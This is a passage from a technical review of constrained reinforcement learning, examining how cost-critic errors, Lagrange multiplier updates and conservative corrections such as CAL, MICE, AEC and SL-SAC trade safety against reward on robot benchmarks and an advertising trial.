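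The two designs therefore look different when they fail. If λ is updated from a critic that underestimates cost, return stays high, λ stays low and the estimated cost looks acceptable. In the mixed design, λ climbs, return falls and the observed cost stays over budget. The second failure is easier to notice, though someone who sees only the rising λ may conclude that the penalty is still too weak.

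The SAC-Lagrangian baseline of Simsir and colleagues, in which a runaway critic ruined the return, has this mixed design. Raising the policy's learning rate from 0.000005 to 0.0003 also made the return on a goal-reaching task collapse to about zero. A policy that learns quickly may exploit the critic's errors before new data can correct them, but Simsir and colleagues did not investigate the cause of the collapse.

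### The October 2026 tail study

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* by Tetteh and Fleming includes a test that resembles the mixed design. They kept SAC-Lagrangian's ordinary cost critic and policy step but updated λ from the ten most recent training episodes. They aimed to bring the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes below 25. With ten episodes, the worst 10% is the single episode with the highest cost. Some runs updated λ from that episode's cost, and others from the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation.

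The results show the expected symptoms. On a goal-reaching task, return approached zero as the penalty grew, but the average cost of the worst tenth of test episodes stayed above about 130, over five times the budget, and often rose. Only runs with λ close to zero kept a high return, and their mean costs were far over budget. On a button-pressing task, return stayed near zero at every penalty strength, and the worst tenth of episodes had average costs between 200 and 420.

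The update signal also made the limit very hard to meet, so a poor critic is not the only possible explanation. If costs are independent from step to step, the highest cost among ten episodes averages 25 only when the mean episode cost is about 18. If each episode costs either 600 or nothing, the mean would have to fall to about 2.5. If no policy can meet such a limit, λ rises indefinitely even with a perfect critic, though a perfect critic should at least have made the agent safer as λ rose.

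Other methods in the study failed in the same way. One replaced the cost critic with a network that predicts the whole distribution of future costs. Another steered the policy without a cost critic by telling the agent how much of its budget remained and penalizing it once the budget ran out. These changes should have helped if the ordinary critic were the sole cause. Some runs also drew a quarter of each batch from the highest-cost stored transitions, which can distort a critic.

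Tetteh and Fleming say that their result doesn't isolate the cause. They suggest that hazards may lie in places the robot has to pass through, so that any penalty on cost also discourages the robot from doing the task. They ran each setting only once and didn't measure the critic's error.

A further experiment shows that reward can collapse without a rising multiplier. They held λ at 0.06 in a different algorithm and changed only the number of hazards on the floor:

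| Hazards | Return | Mean cost of the worst 10% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 41 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 116 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 82 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 177 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 397 |

With 2 and 16 hazards, return was low and the worst episodes were far over budget, although λ never changed. Low return and high cost are therefore not enough to diagnose the failure of the mixed design. The diagnosis also requires evidence that λ is rising and that the critic ranks actions badly. Each row comes from a single run, so the odd result for two hazards may be due to chance variation in training.

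The same study found that ordinary Lagrangian methods can work well on other tasks. For two running and hopping robots with a speed limit, SAC-Lagrangian trained with a budget of 5 or 10 instead of 25 incurred no cost even in the worst tenth of episodes, with returns of 1,000 and 1,693. Those results also come from one run each. Tetteh and Fleming observe that many episodes on such tasks are both safe and rewarding. Cost may also be easier for the critic to estimate there, because it depends directly on the robot's current speed, whereas a hazard is a small area that the robot may reach much later.

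### How well automatic updates work with PPO

Updating the multiplier from observed costs does not necessarily ruin the reward. Spoor and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian, which normally updates λ from episode costs, on eight tasks with two cost limits each and ten runs per setting. With the ordinary dual update, the average cost late in training was within the limit in 12 of the 16 settings and exceeded it by at most 2.8 in the other four. On the goal-reaching task with a limit of 25, agents had an average cost of 25.5 and the return of about 23 mentioned earlier, which was close to the return of 23.8 for agents with the best fixed λ.

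Tetteh and Fleming obtained a return of 10.2 and a mean cost of 55 with PPO-Lagrangian on the same task. They trained for one million steps, while Spoor and colleagues trained for 35 million. At 20,000 steps per batch, one million steps allows 50 updates of λ and 35 million allows 1,750. The two studies also differ in other settings and in how they measure the final cost, so training time may not explain the whole gap. But some of the failures in the tail study could have come from agents that had not finished learning.

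PPO also depends less on its critic than SAC does, because its cost advantages include observed costs from the current policy. A poor critic is therefore less likely to leave the policy update with no useful direction.

The choice of controller mattered even with the same kind of signal. Spoor and colleagues also tested a PID update, using one set of gains for all tasks, and it stayed within the limit in 9 of the 16 settings. On the goal-reaching task with a limit of 10, it ended at a cost of 27.5, while the ordinary update ended at 9.1. The PID gains were so small that an excess of 17.5 adds only 0.00175 to the accumulated part of λ per update, or about 3 over the whole run. λ may still have been rising when the run ended, as with Safe SLAC's four-legged robot.

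Averages also hide large differences between runs. For HalfCheetah with a limit of 25, the ordinary update gave a mean cost of 22.3 with a standard deviation of 15.1 across the ten runs. If the results were roughly normal, about four runs in ten would exceed the limit. Spoor and colleagues therefore ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. Their experiments show that λ can settle near the right value without critic predictions. They didn't compare observed costs with critic predictions, so they don't show how much worse the same agents would have done if λ had been updated from the critic.

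## Correcting the cost critic, and the price in excess caution

Most remedies for an underestimating cost critic raise its predictions. If the increase matches the error, the true cost settles at the budget. A larger increase acts like a smaller budget and reduces the agent's reward, so several methods shrink the correction as the critic improves, or apply it only where the critic is likely to be wrong.

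### How an overestimate of 10 turns a budget of 25 into 15

Suppose λ is updated from the critic's estimate, and a correction adds 10 to an estimate that was already accurate. At a true cost of 25 the estimate is 35, so with η = 0.035 each update raises λ by 0.35. λ stops rising only when the estimate falls to 25, which happens at a true cost of 15. If every decision resembles the crossing, where going straight adds about 2 to the cost and 2.4 to the reward, the robot gives up about five shortcuts and 12 units of reward per episode. λ still settles at about 1.21, so the loss can't be detected from its final value.

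The same addition has a different result if the critic was wrong to begin with:

| Error before the correction | Error after adding 10 | True cost at rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 | 15 |
| −4 | +6 | 19 |
| −10 | 0 | 25 |
| −15 | −5 | 30 |

On the critic's discounted scale, where the budget is 2.5, the prediction only has to be 1 too high to turn 25 into 15.

This loss comes from the dual update. If λ is updated from observed episode costs, adding the same amount to every cost estimate is harmless, but a correction that differs between actions still affects the policy step.

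### CAL: a margin based on disagreement

Wu and colleagues call their algorithm CAL, for Conservative Augmented Lagrangian. It trains four to six cost critics on the same data. The critics start from different random weights, and each one learns from its own one-step target. For every action, CAL then computes

corrected cost = mean prediction + k × standard deviation of the predictions

The reasoning is that critics with plenty of relevant data should agree, so disagreement indicates a lack of data. Wu and colleagues set k to 0.5 on all but one task, where they used 0.8.

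Suppose four critics predict costs of 2.0, 2.2, 2.6 and 2.8. The mean is 2.4 and the standard deviation is 0.32, so the corrected cost is 2.56. If these figures were typical of the whole batch and the limit were 2.5, using the mean would lower λ, while using the corrected cost would raise it. CAL uses the corrected cost in both the policy step and the dual update, but leaves the margin out of the critics' targets so that it doesn't build up through bootstrapping.

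The margin changes the predicted costs and also the differences between actions. Suppose that at the crossing, the critics' predictions have a standard deviation of 1 for going straight and 0.1 for the detour. The corrected costs are then 3.48 and 1.04, and the detour becomes the better choice once λ exceeds 0.98 instead of 1.21. If the detour is the unfamiliar route and the standard deviations are swapped, λ has to exceed 1.56. The margin therefore favours familiar actions, which are not always safe.

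Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the critics share. If all four predictions above were 0.5 too low, the corrected cost would still be 0.34 too low, and removing the error would take a k of about 1.6. Wu and colleagues saw something like this on a button-pressing task, where the corrected cost did not overestimate the true cost early in training. They attribute this to sparse costs, which make the values harder to learn. Critics trained on hardly any costs can all predict almost zero, which makes the margin almost zero too.

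### The quadratic penalty

CAL's second component is a penalty on the squared difference between the corrected cost and the limit. In the policy step, it replaces λ with

λ̃ = max(0, λ + c × (corrected cost − limit))

where c is a constant, 10 on most tasks. With λ = 1 and a limit of 2.5, a corrected cost of 2.56 gives λ̃ = 1.6, and a corrected cost of 2.4 gives λ̃ = 0. The policy thus responds to a violation at once, without waiting for λ to build up, and the pressure ends as soon as the violation does. The proportional term of a PID controller works in much the same way.

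When λ settles at a positive value, the corrected cost equals the limit and the extra term is zero, so the penalty damps oscillation without changing the final cost. It also doesn't correct the critics. In the short run it makes the policy more sensitive to their errors, since an estimate that is 0.1 too low immediately lowers λ̃ by 1.

Wu and colleagues argue that the two components reinforce each other. A steadier policy collects more data about the same states and actions, so the critics' estimates converge and the margin shrinks. On a speed-limited hopping robot and the button-pressing task, the disagreement between critics fell towards zero and the corrected cost approached the average from test episodes. If this continues, the true cost ends near the budget and the excess caution is temporary.

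### What the ablations of CAL show

Raising k generally lowered cost in training and in tests, but setting it too high reduced reward. At k = 0, violations increased, and on two tasks the agent never met the constraint. Without the quadratic penalty, cost oscillated severely, which hurt both reward and constraint satisfaction. A larger c reduced the oscillations but slowed the growth of reward, and a very large c penalized the policy so heavily for exceeding the conservative limit that the policy hardly moved towards the real limit.

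The penalty also reduced the need for a large margin. CAL with k = 0.5 had far fewer violations during training than a version with a much larger k and no penalty. Some of the violations therefore came from oscillation, which a larger margin addresses only indirectly, by keeping the whole oscillation further below the limit. The number of critics mattered less, although more critics helped on a harder driving task.

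These ablations omit an obvious alternative: setting k to zero and lowering the budget. Raising k and lowering the budget both reduce cost and reward, so a fair test would compare their returns at the same true cost. If a lower budget did equally well, using the disagreement between the critics would add nothing beyond a stricter limit.

### The advertising trial

Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on a commercial advertising platform. An automatic policy bids for advertising slots on behalf of advertisers, and the aim is to maximise what they pay in total while giving each one at least a target return on investment. The four-week trial covered 47,244 advertisers and 204.8 million bidding records. The policy could change only once a week, so a bad estimate stayed in use for a whole week. The results for the last two weeks were:

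| Method | Payments, week 3 | Violation rate, week 3 | Payments, week 4 | Violation rate, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | 208.65 | 18.15% | 226.37 | 17.26% |
| CUP | 59.47 | 20.88% | 95.80 | 19.50% |
| CVPO | 25.20 | 21.38% | 51.06 | 20.52% |
| SAC with a PID multiplier | 29.71 | 23.12% | 58.22 | 23.07% |
| WCSAC | 0 | 22.57% | 25.61 | 22.70% |

CAL had the highest payments and the lowest violation rate in both weeks, though it still violated the constraint in more than one in six cases. Its caution therefore did not reduce revenue relative to the other methods compared. The size of its advantage in payments is hard to judge because Wu and colleagues normalised the figures to protect the platform's data, and WCSAC's payment of 0 suggests that zero on this scale doesn't mean zero money.

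The trial's constraint also differs from an ordinary cost budget. It concerns a ratio of payments to revenue, so CAL's dual update used the reward critic as well as the cost critics, and errors in either could affect λ. The trial tested CAL as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the result came from the margin.

### MICE: an added cost near remembered hazards

CAL's margin depends on what the critics disagree about. Gao and colleagues instead raise predicted cost near places where the agent has recently incurred a cost. Their method, MICE (Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation), works in four steps:

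1. It stores the states in which the previous policy incurred a cost, compressed to fewer dimensions by a random projection.
2. For each new state, it finds the ten nearest stored states and gives each a similarity of ξ/(distance² + ξ), with ξ = 0.001.
3. It takes the square root of the sum of these similarities as an added cost, which it normalises and multiplies by a weight β.
4. It adds the result to the real cost in the critic's target, and adjusts β by comparing the critic's predictions with observed discounted costs.

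Before normalisation, a state that matches all ten neighbours exactly has an added cost of √10, or 3.16. The added cost falls to 2.24 at a squared distance of 0.001 from all ten, and to 0.31 at 0.1. It therefore lowers the ranking of actions that lead towards known hazards. Because the added cost is part of the target, bootstrapping carries it back to earlier states, which gives the agent some warning before it reaches the hazard.

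The added cost can also affect the dual signal. In the version of MICE with a PID-controlled multiplier, λ depends on the current policy's measured cost plus the average cost advantage times 1/(1 − γ), and the advantage includes the added cost. If the added cost averages 0.01 per step, it raises this signal by 1 on the discounted scale, which is enough to reduce an effective budget of 25 to 15. This assumes that the critic used to compute the advantage predicts only real costs, as in the derivation by Gao and colleagues. If the critic has also learned to predict the added cost, that cost cancels out of the average advantage like any other level error and affects only the ranking.

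Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four speed-limited robots, with a budget of 25 and six runs per method. On the navigation tasks, it had far fewer violations than the baselines and similar or better returns. On the speed-limited robots, it stayed within the budget throughout training. It also adapted to budgets of 0 and 15 on a goal-reaching task. Excess caution evidently reduced reward only slightly, at least on tasks where the agent can avoid hazards and still do well.

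### Adding a constant instead

Gao and colleagues used the constant additions described earlier to check that MICE does more than make the agent cautious. Return fell with these additions, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3. They conclude that a larger estimate is not enough and that the increase has to be in the right places.

There may be a simpler reason for the odd order of 3 and 5. If the constant is added to the critic's output, it lowers the cost predicted from the advantages, as explained earlier for CPO. With one-step advantages, a critic that is too high by 3 or 5 makes the dual signal too low by the same amount. This explanation is possible but not certain, because Gao and colleagues describe the constants both as replacements for the added cost and as additions to the cost value function. It would mean that the experiment tested a correction with the wrong sign,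 not an excess of caution.

### Can the critic converge to the true cost if MICE keeps adding to it?

Gao and colleagues prove that MICE's cost critic converges to the true value. A critic that keeps learning from inflated costs can't do that, and the proof works because the added cost fades to zero. The weight β follows the rule

β ← max(0, γⁿ(β − α × error/added cost))

where n counts the updates, α is the learning rate, and the error is the predicted cost minus the observed one. An underestimate makes the error negative, which raises β. But the factor γⁿ shrinks the result, and it does so whether or not the critic has improved.

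Suppose β is 1, α is 0.1, the added cost is 0.5 and the critic is 2 too low. The bracket comes to 1.4, and with γ = 0.99 the new weight depends on how late in training this happens:

| Update number, n | γⁿ | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.009 |

The weight falls faster than the table suggests, because each update shrinks the already reduced weight. By update 500, MICE is practically an ordinary critic, even if that critic still underestimates costs.

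The theorem also assumes a finite problem, a separate table entry for every state-action pair, and infinitely many visits to each pair. An ordinary critic converges under the same conditions. The proof therefore shows that the critic still converges with the added cost, but not that the added cost corrects an error that would otherwise persist, such as one from a network too coarse to represent a hazard.

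A second theorem bounds the true cost after an update by

d − I + the slack in CPO's own bound

where I is the total discounted added cost. This is the safety margin that the method buys, and it has the same form as the resting point d − b for an overestimate of b. As β goes to zero, I goes to zero as well, and the bound returns to CPO's. MICE can have the margin early in training and an unbiased critic later, but it can't have both at once.

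In the experiments, the gap between MICE's predictions and the average cost of 1,000 test episodes approached zero, while the baselines kept underestimating the cost. This is encouraging, but part of the improvement could come from the policy, because a critic has less room to underestimate when the agent incurs little cost.

### Taking the larger of two predictions

The cost equivalent of TD3's rule is to take the larger of two predictions, which requires no memory or test episodes. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in an algorithm called ALaM. The paper calls it clipped double Q-learning, which for rewards means taking the smaller prediction, but its formulas take the larger one for cost. ALaM applies the rule in the critics' targets, the policy step and the multiplier's target, so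 it changes the level and ranking of the cost estimates as well as the signal that updates the multiplier.

ALaM constrains cost in each state instead of setting an episode budget. A neural network outputs a separate λ for each state, and the predicted discounted cost must stay below 0.1 in every state. At γ = 0.99, a certain cost of 1 is acceptable only if it is at least 230 steps away. An overestimate of 0.1 is therefore enough to bring a perfectly safe state to the limit.

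The strict form of the constraint sets the limit at zero, so any positive error would raise λ at every update, even in a state with no danger. Zhang, Yang and colleagues relaxed the limit to 0.1 to prevent overly conservative policies, and this tolerance also absorbs small overestimates.

ALaM achieved the best overall balance of return and cost across eight tasks, but it also uses a quadratic penalty like CAL's and a new way of training the multiplier network. The ablation tests the training method but not the paired critics, so it doesn't show whether taking the larger of their predictions helped.

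### An ensemble that corrects in both directions

A fixed rule can't suit every stage of training, because the bias depends on λ. In the earlier example with errors of ±0.5, taking the larger of two predictions leaves an excess of 0.06 when the policy minimises cost and 0.25 when it ignores cost. The rule therefore overcorrects most when λ is near zero and the agent needs the least caution.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues, in *Enhancing Off-Policy Constrained Reinforcement Learning through Adaptive Ensemble C Estimation* (2024), demonstrate this dependence using a speed-limited hopping robot. They fixed λ at 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 and compared three cost estimates, which were the smaller, the larger and the mean of two predictions. The critic overestimated cost in some settings and underestimated it in others, and none of the three suited all four values of λ.

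Adaptive Ensemble C-learning (AEC) trains N cost critics and averages their predictions after discarding |K| of them. It discards the lowest predictions if K is positive and the highest if K is negative. If five critics predict 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the target uses 3 at K = 0, 4 at K = 2 and 2 at K = −2. A controller sets K by running the current policy for a test trajectory and comparing the critics' predictions with the discounted costs that follow. With positive gains, the printed formula would raise K after an overestimate and make the error worse, so the gains have to be negative.

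A theorem supports the idea for tied actions with independent errors between −τ and τ. The expected bias rises with K, and with enough critics it is negative at the lowest K and positive at the highest, so some K in between should bring it close to zero. The printed lower bound for the highest K can't be right, since it exceeds γτ, the largest bias such errors can produce. The conclusion still holds, because the highest of many independent predictions is too high.

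AEC also stores the first state of each episode in a separate buffer and updates λ from the critics' predictions for those states. This removes the starting-state mismatch described earlier, but the cost limit still has to be on the discounted scale.

If the controller works, the final cost should be close to the budget, not consistently above or below it. But K is a single number for the whole task. If the critics are 2 too low near hazards and 2 too high elsewhere, and the test trajectory has equal numbers of both kinds of state, the average error is zero and K doesn't change. The observed costs from the test trajectories could also update λ directly, so the benefit of AEC is a better critic for the policy step.

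### Correcting a mean or constraining a tail

CAL, MICE and AEC are all designed to estimate expected cost accurately, at least eventually. A method that constrains the worst outcomes rather than the expected cost has a mean cost below the budget even if every estimate is perfect.

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (SL-SAC), for example, uses a cost critic that predicts the whole distribution of costs. Given a fraction such as 0.9, the critic outputs the cost that 90% of outcomes don't exceed. The policy step penalises the average of the upper half of this distribution. The dual update compares the budget with the average observed cost of the highest-cost half of recent episodes, so the critic's errors don't enter it directly. The paper gives this as its reason for using observed costs.

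This is stricter than a limit on the mean, by an amount that depends on the spread of the costs. In the running example, with independent costs on each step, the upper half averages 25 when the mean is about 21. If each episode has a cost of either 600 or 0, the mean has to fall to 12.5 for the upper half to average 25. Neither gap is an error. Someone who cares about bad episodes may want the extra strictness, and it is excess conservatism only if the designer wanted to limit the mean.

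The paper proves that a tail signal is never smaller than the mean of the same episodes and calls it a stronger signal of violation. Suppose the cost limit is 25, and five recent episodes cost 10 and five cost 30. The mean is 20, so an ordinary update with η = 0.035 lowers λ by 0.175. The upper half averages 30, so SL-SAC's update would raise λ by 0.175. The tail signal is stronger because it enforces a stricter constraint, but that doesn't make it a better estimate of expected cost.

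CAL's margin also depends on a spread, in this case the disagreement among its critics, which more data can reduce to zero. The spread in SL-SAC comes from chance events in the episode and remains however much data the agent collects.

Predicting a tail is also harder than predicting a mean. If δ is the root-mean-square error of the predicted distribution, the paper bounds the error in the average of the worst fraction ε by δ/√ε. The bound is 1.4δ for the worst half and 3.2δ for the worst tenth. Tightening the limit by this amount would guarantee safety, but the paper doesn't do this in its experiments because calculating δ requires the true distribution.

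SL-SAC's average cost was below the budget of 25 on all ten benchmark tasks, often by a wide margin. The table compares it on seven of them with the highest-earning off-policy baseline that also met the budget:

| Task | SL-SAC return | SL-SAC cost | Baseline return | Baseline cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 3,104 | 3.6 | 2,846 | 10.6 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 2,828 | 0 | 2,814 | 0 |
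| Hopper, speed limit | 1,293 | 12.5 | 1,040 | 15.4 |
| Car Goal | 22.2 | 10.1 | 23.9 | 21.5 |
| Car Circle | 17.7 | 8.9 | 28.4 | 11.3 |
| Point Goal | 11.0 | 16.9 | 16.4 | 17.4 |
| Point Circle | 46.7 | 19.2 | 69.6 | 4.0 |

An agent can leave part of its cost budget unused without losing reward. On the three speed-limited robots, SL-SAC earned the most reward and had the lowest or equal lowest cost. On Car Goal it used half as much of the budget as the baseline and earned slightly less, so caution seems to have reduced its reward. On Point Circle it earned less at a higher cost, which caution can't explain. SL-SAC also trains its reward critics differently, and the table doesn't separate the effect of that change from the effect of the tail constraint.

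An ablation varied the tail fraction from 0.2 to 1, where 1 is the ordinary mean. Smaller fractions led to lower costs with competitive returns, while the mean version's costs often hovered around the limit or exceeded it. A correct mean constraint should keep costs around the limit, so the lower costs at smaller fractions reflect a stricter target rather than a corrected critic.

### When pessimism flattens the cost map

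Bethell and colleagues argue that existing safety methods often produce either overly conservative policies or diffuse cost estimates that weaken the policy gradient. An agent with diffuse estimates could stop learning because its critic no longer provides a direction toward safer behavior.

Adding the same amount to every cost estimate preserves the differences between actions unless the estimates have a ceiling. Suppose a critic predicts the probability of failure, which can't exceed 1, and two actions have true probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6. Adding 0.5 gives 0.7 and 1, so the difference shrinks from 0.4 to 0.3. Adding 0.8 gives 1 for both, and raising λ then doesn't help because it multiplies a difference of zero. An uneven correction can shrink differences even without a ceiling. For example, adding a margin of 2 only to unfamiliar actions makes one with a cost of 1 look as bad as a familiar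 action with a cost of 3.

One argument for deliberately overestimating cost is that it keeps the agent safer while it is still learning. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* trains a critic to be pessimistic about safety and proves an upper limit on the probability of catastrophic failure at every training iteration. The paper describes a trade-off between safety and policy improvement, but proves that in the long run the method converges no more slowly than standard reinforcement learning. By this analysis, caution slows policy improvement mainly early in training.

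The Uncertain Safety Critic of Bethell and colleagues both supports the objection and addresses it. It varies its pessimism with the critic's uncertainty, so that the predictions keep their contrast where uncertainty is low. In the driving comparison described earlier, the error in its cost gradients was more than 80% below a standard critic's. This shows that a pessimistic critic can still move the policy in the right direction. It doesn't establish that flat predictions are why other methods earn less reward, since a pessimistic dual signal would also reduce reward.

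Adding pessimism only where the critic is uncertain also distorts the multiplier update less. Suppose the cost limit is 2.5 on the critic's discounted scale, which corresponds to a budget of 25. A margin of 0.5 in every state makes the predicted cost 0.5 too high and lowers the effective budget to 20. If the margin applies only in the 2% of visited states where the critic is uncertain, the average prediction rises by 0.01 and the effective budget falls only to 24.9. The policy update still uses the full margin in those states.

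Even a well-placed margin can last longer than it should, because the critics' estimates continue to differ in areas that a cautious agent avoids. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Cost-Constrained Optimistic Exploration* addresses this by combining conservative cost predictions with deliberate exploration under a bound on cost. The agent can then visit some of the areas where these estimates are uncertain, but it incurs some of the costs the margin was meant to prevent.
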